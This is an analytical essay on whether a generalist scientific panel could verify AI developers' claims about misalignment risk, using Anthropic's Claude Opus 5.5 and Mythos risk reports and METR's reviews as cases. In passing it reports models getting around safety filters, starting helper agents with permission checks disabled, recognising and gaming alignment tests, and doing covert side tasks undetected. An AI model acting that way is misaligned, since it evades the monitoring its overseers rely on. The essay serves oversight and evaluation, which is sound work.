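The government does have stronger powers. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest model three days after it became widely available, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported on 26 June that the government was letting some American firms have the model.

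All of this concerned who could use the models and for what. A panel would need the power to examine how a model works, which is separate from the power to stop a company from selling it. The simplest way to get that power may be through purchasing contracts. An agency buying access to a model could require the company to let the agency's scientific advisers test it without safeguards and question the staff who trained it. The dispute over lawful purposes suggests that a company might refuse, but inspection should be easier to accept than unlimited use.

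### What access costs

Every additional person with access is another possible leak. Anthropic gave the White House a list of 111 organisations that were due to receive Mythos early, and officials later learned that roughly 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among n organisations would be

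1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each organisation independently has a 1 per cent risk of an incident, the chance of at least one is 67 per cent for 111 organisations and 80 per cent for 161. For ten reviewers with the same individual risk, it is about 10 per cent. A small panel therefore adds little to the risk a company already runs when it shares a model with customers. Weights need more care, because a company can cut off a customer's account but cannot recall a stolen copy. Reviewers who need the weights should work on the company's premises and take away only their notes.

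Working there makes the reviewers dependent on their host. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. It also wrote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. JASON could lose an AI company's goodwill more easily than METR could, since its money comes from government sponsors and its members have other jobs. But a panel can't check whether anything has changed if the company never invites it back.

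The people and equipment that make access useful may be the largest cost. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their white-box tools too long and noisy to use, and had to filter it in several stages. Their Llama model's 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a physicist who received that file would have no obvious way to start. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also had to switch off a filter on GPT-5.6 Sol that had been interfering with the team's analysis of the attack. A summer study would need engineers to set all this up before the members arrived, and specialists who knew which tools tend to mislead.

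### The least access for each kind of claim

Reviewers usually need less access to verify a claim that something happened than a claim that it didn't, because one clear example can establish the first. The estimates below assume that the reviewers have competent engineers and are allowed to publish their conclusions.

| Claim | Least access that would suffice |
|---|---|
| The developer's published argument is sound | The full report and written answers to questions |
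| The model misbehaves in a way users can see | Ordinary queries |
| The model is well behaved even without its filters | Queries with the safeguards off and the reasoning visible, as strong evidence but not proof |
| The model can't do a certain dangerous task | Fine-tuning on that task |
| The model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching | The third rung and the right to run new tests. If the difference is small, also its internal activity |
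| Training did not encourage the model to hide things | Training tasks, scoring rules and several earlier versions |
| An incident happened as the developer describes | Complete logs that the reviewers can sample themselves, and interviews with staff |
| An incident had the cause the developer gives | All of that, plus the model itself, to rerun the events under changed conditions |
| The model is aligned | Every rung, and at present probably not even that |

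The Hugging Face investigators had most of the access that the seventh claim requires, but they lacked the model they would have needed for the eighth. METR had enough access for the first claim when it reviewed Opus 4.6. A company that gives a panel less access than a claim requires should expect the panel to leave that claim out of its report.

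## Which alignment questions could a generalist panel answer?

A generalist panel could judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion and whether a risk estimate follows from its assumptions. It would need specialists to find out whether a particular model has hidden aims. Nobody can yet reliably predict how future models will behave. How much risk to accept is mostly a question of values. Developers' safety reports tend to mix these questions, so a panel would first have to separate them.

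### Five questions

Scientists from any experimental field know how to ask whether an experiment supports its conclusion. They could examine, for example, a figure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters, or starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. A panel would ask how many outputs were monitored and how many cases the monitoring missed. If there were ten million outputs, 0.01 per cent would be 1,000 cases, and if the monitoring caught only half of all cases, the true number would be 2,000.

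Anthropic added that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Generalists usually lack the experience to judge motives like this. They are better able to notice what a test leaves out. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Testers used to check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake it made while booking. How strong the evidence must be before somebody acts on it is the part of this question that isn't scientific. A regulator who fears missing a danger will act on weaker evidence than a company that fears a needless delay.

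Physicists and engineers also have long experience checking whether a risk estimate follows from its assumptions. They know, for instance, that two safeguards protect little better than one if the same fault disables both. But they don't know enough to supply the assumptions, such as how often a monitor catches a model that is trying to evade it. Someone also has to decide which harms to count, which science can't settle.

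Generalists can suggest experiments to test whether a model has hidden aims, but they have little practice with the tools. Even the experienced team in the sandbagging game did no better than chance. Non-scientists can contribute too, because a model's developers and its users may want different things, and someone has to decide whose wishes count. For example, a shop may want its chatbot to discourage refunds while a customer wants to know her legal rights.

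Neither generalists nor specialists have a theory that predicts how future models will behave. METR spent eleven weeks studying AI research at Anthropic in 2026 and saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A panel could help most by saying how wide the uncertainty is. Much also depends on decisions that no scientist can predict. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants the industry to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagree.

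A panel can do the arithmetic on acceptable risk. Suppose each new frontier model carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers released 20 such models a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

A risk that sounds small for one model may not be small for an industry. The panel has no special authority to say whether the benefits of AI justify that risk, or whether some people may impose it on others. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has called AI leaders' warnings alarmist, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. A panel could correct factual errors in his view, but it couldn't overrule his judgment about which risks are worth taking. JASON usually stays out of policy, and that would serve it well here.

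### The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It also did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the speed of its AI development.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument for "low". The middle column below is a judgement about the least a panel would need to check each one.

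| Anthropic's claim | What a panel would need | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly | Specialists at work on the model | Whether further training brings out abilities that Anthropic missed |
| 2. Known misalignment will probably do little harm | Data | How often the known faults occur, and how many cases the monitoring misses |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Specialists at work on the model | Whether new tests, or the model's internal activity, reveal any |
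| 4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that nobody has noticed, will probably do little harm | Specialists at work on the model | Whether they can find such a situation |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or limited to certain situations | Data | How often the safeguards catch misbehaviour that testers have planted |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one if the misalignment is unnoticed and affects everything | Specialists at work on the model | Whether a model that tries hard can get past the safeguards |
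| 7. Anthropic has considered the right threats | The text | Whether it has left out an obvious route to harm |
| 8. There is little risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned | Data | Security and training records |

A panel can check only one claim in eight from the text, but it could still learn something about the others by reading how Anthropic combines its evidence. Anthropic has four reasons for thinking that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Its experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how it trained these models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.

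Suppose that, starting from even odds, "unlikely" means 20 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" means a third. Each of the two stronger reasons then divides the odds by four, and each of the two weaker ones divides them by two. If the reasons are independent, the odds of misalignment become

1 ÷ (4 × 4 × 2 × 2) = 1 to 64

which is about 1.5 per cent. If the four reasons all rest on the same evidence, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Suppose also that "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means the safeguards work 60 per cent of the time. The remaining risk is then either 0.6 or 8 per cent, and it's hard to call both of those "low".

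These percentages are not Anthropic's, but a panel could ask the company for its own and repeat the calculation. Specialists would have to judge how much the four reasons overlap. They probably overlap somewhat, because if a model can recognise and game today's alignment tests and its predecessors could too, their good results are also less reassuring. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

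A careful reader would also notice that Anthropic published the argument, which centres on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, the month before Opus 5.5 came out. When the company released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again described only what had changed. The new model was better at acting covertly, which weakened claim 1 and parts of claims 3 and 4, but Anthropic kept its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating but worried that Anthropic could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer held. A standing panel could keep a list of these changes and ask for a new argument when their combined effect is large.

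Anthropic has already raised the rating once, from "very low" to "low" in August, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A panel would need no technical knowledge to ask what further evidence would lead Anthropic to raise it again. The answer would show whether bad news can change the rating.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score so far on the company's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But the system card reports that in tests of agents, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in normal use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Both results can be true because a model can stay within the limits its user sets and still help a user with bad intentions. A panel should make sure that officials don't take the good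 alignment score as evidence that the model reliably refuses malicious requests.

People outside Anthropic have already tried to assess the argument by reading it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs it from the 186-page public report. Specialists at METR had little more material. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The risk report also contains a review by Claude, which no panel should count as independent.

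### Did AI double the speed of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's finding about AI research depends on four claims:

- Opus 5.5 is about as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, or slightly better. A panel could check this with the test data.
- It is far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. Specialists would have to give it real research to do and judge the results.
- The company's measures show no sustained doubling of speed caused by AI. A panel would need the data, and specialists to help separate AI's contribution from other causes.
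- External testing agreed. A panel could check what this means by reading the testers' own account.

The last of these covers less than it might seem. METR (2026) wrote that it had not assessed Opus 5.5's alignment or tried to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR had ten business days to test the model remotely, used five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but could review and edit the summary.

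METR's later and much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), helps show what data would add. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models and let the investigators interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A statistician would want to know how much this estimate depends on the method. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

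METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80 per cent of the increase above the old speed, AI alone had multiplied the speed by

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The ends of METR's interval correspond to speedups of 1.4x and 2.4x. A panel with these numbers would probably conclude that AI had not quite doubled the speed, but that nobody could rule out a doubling. The study included newer models, so it doesn't refute the September card, but it shows how close the question was.

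Estimating AI's share is harder than doing this sum, because it requires a guess at what the same researchers would have done without AI. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and a physicist could show why even an accurate figure might mislead. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast but the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as ever, the overall speed-up is

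1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85

Specialists disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy. He reached the same view from the figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, but when it refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Mowshowitz argued that the company therefore couldn't be confident that the speedup was below 2.

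His objection is reasonable but leaves out a step. The 1.88 figure covers the whole acceleration. If AI caused 80 per cent of it, the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's own contribution was a doubling, and that is near the top of Anthropic's interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The answer therefore depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure, the least certain number in the calculation.

Anthropic then settled part of the dispute. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, it updated its filing to sell shares to the public. It wrote there that it had met the policy's threshold, because the company need only "observe or expect" a certain acceleration, and it expected one from future models. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card had covered only what Anthropic's measures showed. Someone who compared that summary with the policy could have asked in September what the company expected. The comparison takes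 patience with documents, and a panel of scientists or lawyers could do it as well as any AI researcher.

Most people can't do the checks that need data, because Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may be right about that danger, which is a reason to let a small panel see the evidence in private.

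### The case for generalists, and the replies

The best reason to use generalists is that few specialists are free of ties to the developers. Most people with hands-on experience of frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or need the companies' permission to test. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop working with them. A university physicist with a secure job is less vulnerable to that pressure.

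David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. He resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. If he already had these doubts when the Astra card was published, its readers couldn't have known. A developer's report states the company's position, and the people who know most about it may not be free to disagree in public.

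But ties don't always keep specialists quiet. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, but it still reported that the company had nearly doubled its pace while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Ties can also make a specialist more credible, and Robinson's criticism carries weight because he had worked at OpenAI. The studies of grant review suggest that a slightly biased specialist is often more useful than an impartial outsider. A panel could therefore take evidence from people with ties, as long as it knows what those ties are and others write the conclusions.

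Outsiders may also question what specialists take for granted. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An outsider whose reputation didn't depend on a low estimate might have asked for the data sooner.

But there is little evidence that outsiders do this in practice. JASON accepted the common view of AGI in 2017, and generalist forecasters have underestimated AI progress more than experts have. Outsiders are more likely to help when they have seen the same mistake in their own field. An engineer who has investigated plane crashes will ask whether two safeguards can fail together, but may have no reason to doubt a forecast.

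### The case against, and the replies

Generalists lack the unwritten know-how that specialists use to judge how much weight a result deserves. For example, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic called this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. A generalist might mistake this result for strong evidence or overlook it, and would struggle to explain why Anthropic's reading was right or wrong.

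A panel can hire specialists to do the tests and keep the final judgement for itself, as a court does with expert witnesses. This works fairly well when the specialists disagree in front of the panel, because each has a reason to expose the other's weak points. But if they agree for reasons they can't put into words, the panel has no good basis for deciding whether to trust or overrule them.

Generalists also depend on whoever briefs them. The panel can easily remedy part of this by choosing its own briefers and publishing the list. It could invite former employees and researchers from rival companies, and ask each for the best evidence against their own view. But former employees' knowledge soon goes out of date, and some may have signed agreements not to talk.

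Choosing good briefers isn't enough. Stuart Russell briefed JASON in 2016, and its report still misdescribed what researchers thought about the dangers of AI. The members have to know what to ask, so a panel should probably include a few alignment specialists from the start. The specialists would have to declare their ties, and the panel would lose some of the independence that justified it.

### Two bodies that governments have asked

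The International AI Safety Report of 2026 relied on specialists, with more than 100 AI experts contributing and Yoshua Bengio as chair. They summarised published research for governments and did not certify any particular model. The group was large enough that no single employer could easily control the result, and its members could recognise weak studies in their own areas. But they still depended on what developers had chosen to publish.

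The United States has turned to a very different group, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the council. NDTV reports that the study is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The same council called for a new health data architecture in 2010, but its members have changed since then.

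The Russian news site The Insider, in *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ*, listed the first appointments. They fall into these groups:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that build frontier models | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google) |
| Companies that sell chips, computers or cloud computing | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
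| Investment | David Sacks (co-chair), Marc Andreessen, David Friedberg |
| Other businesses | Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems), Jacob DeWitte |
| Government | Michael Kratsios (co-chair), the president's science adviser |
| Physics | John Martinis |

The council can have up to 24 members and the White House promised more appointments, so the list may have grown. Sacks was still a member in November, after stepping down as the administration's AI adviser.

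Seven of these 15 people run, or helped to found, companies that build frontier models or sell the computing power those models need. Martinis is the only one whose main work is scientific research, and none is known for work on alignment. The council therefore lacks experience with alignment, as a generalist panel would, and also lacks such a panel's independence. Its members do know how large technology companies work, and some could tell when a company isn't following its own internal controls. But Zuckerberg and Brin would help set standards for their own companies and for their rivals Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which is represented on the council.

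The White House has not announced that the council will have the right to inspect models, logs or training records. The government's own testing centre could not easily do this work instead. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Its staff have recently been asked to report informally to the White House, which worries critics who want its findings kept free of politics.

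The council's study has no announced deadline. The 120-day limit Bloomberg mentions applies to the task force's own report, which would be due around early February 2027 if the count began in early October. The Associated Press described the council's study on 8 November but reported no findings.

The council could improve the study by giving the technical work to scientists without industry ties and publishing their names. Those scientists could examine the published safety arguments much as a panel could examine the safety argument for Opus 5.5. "Accountability" is largely a question of law and policy, which a presidential council may properly address. The council's scientists could not reach firm conclusions about "model control" unless the companies gave them access, and council members run some of those companies.
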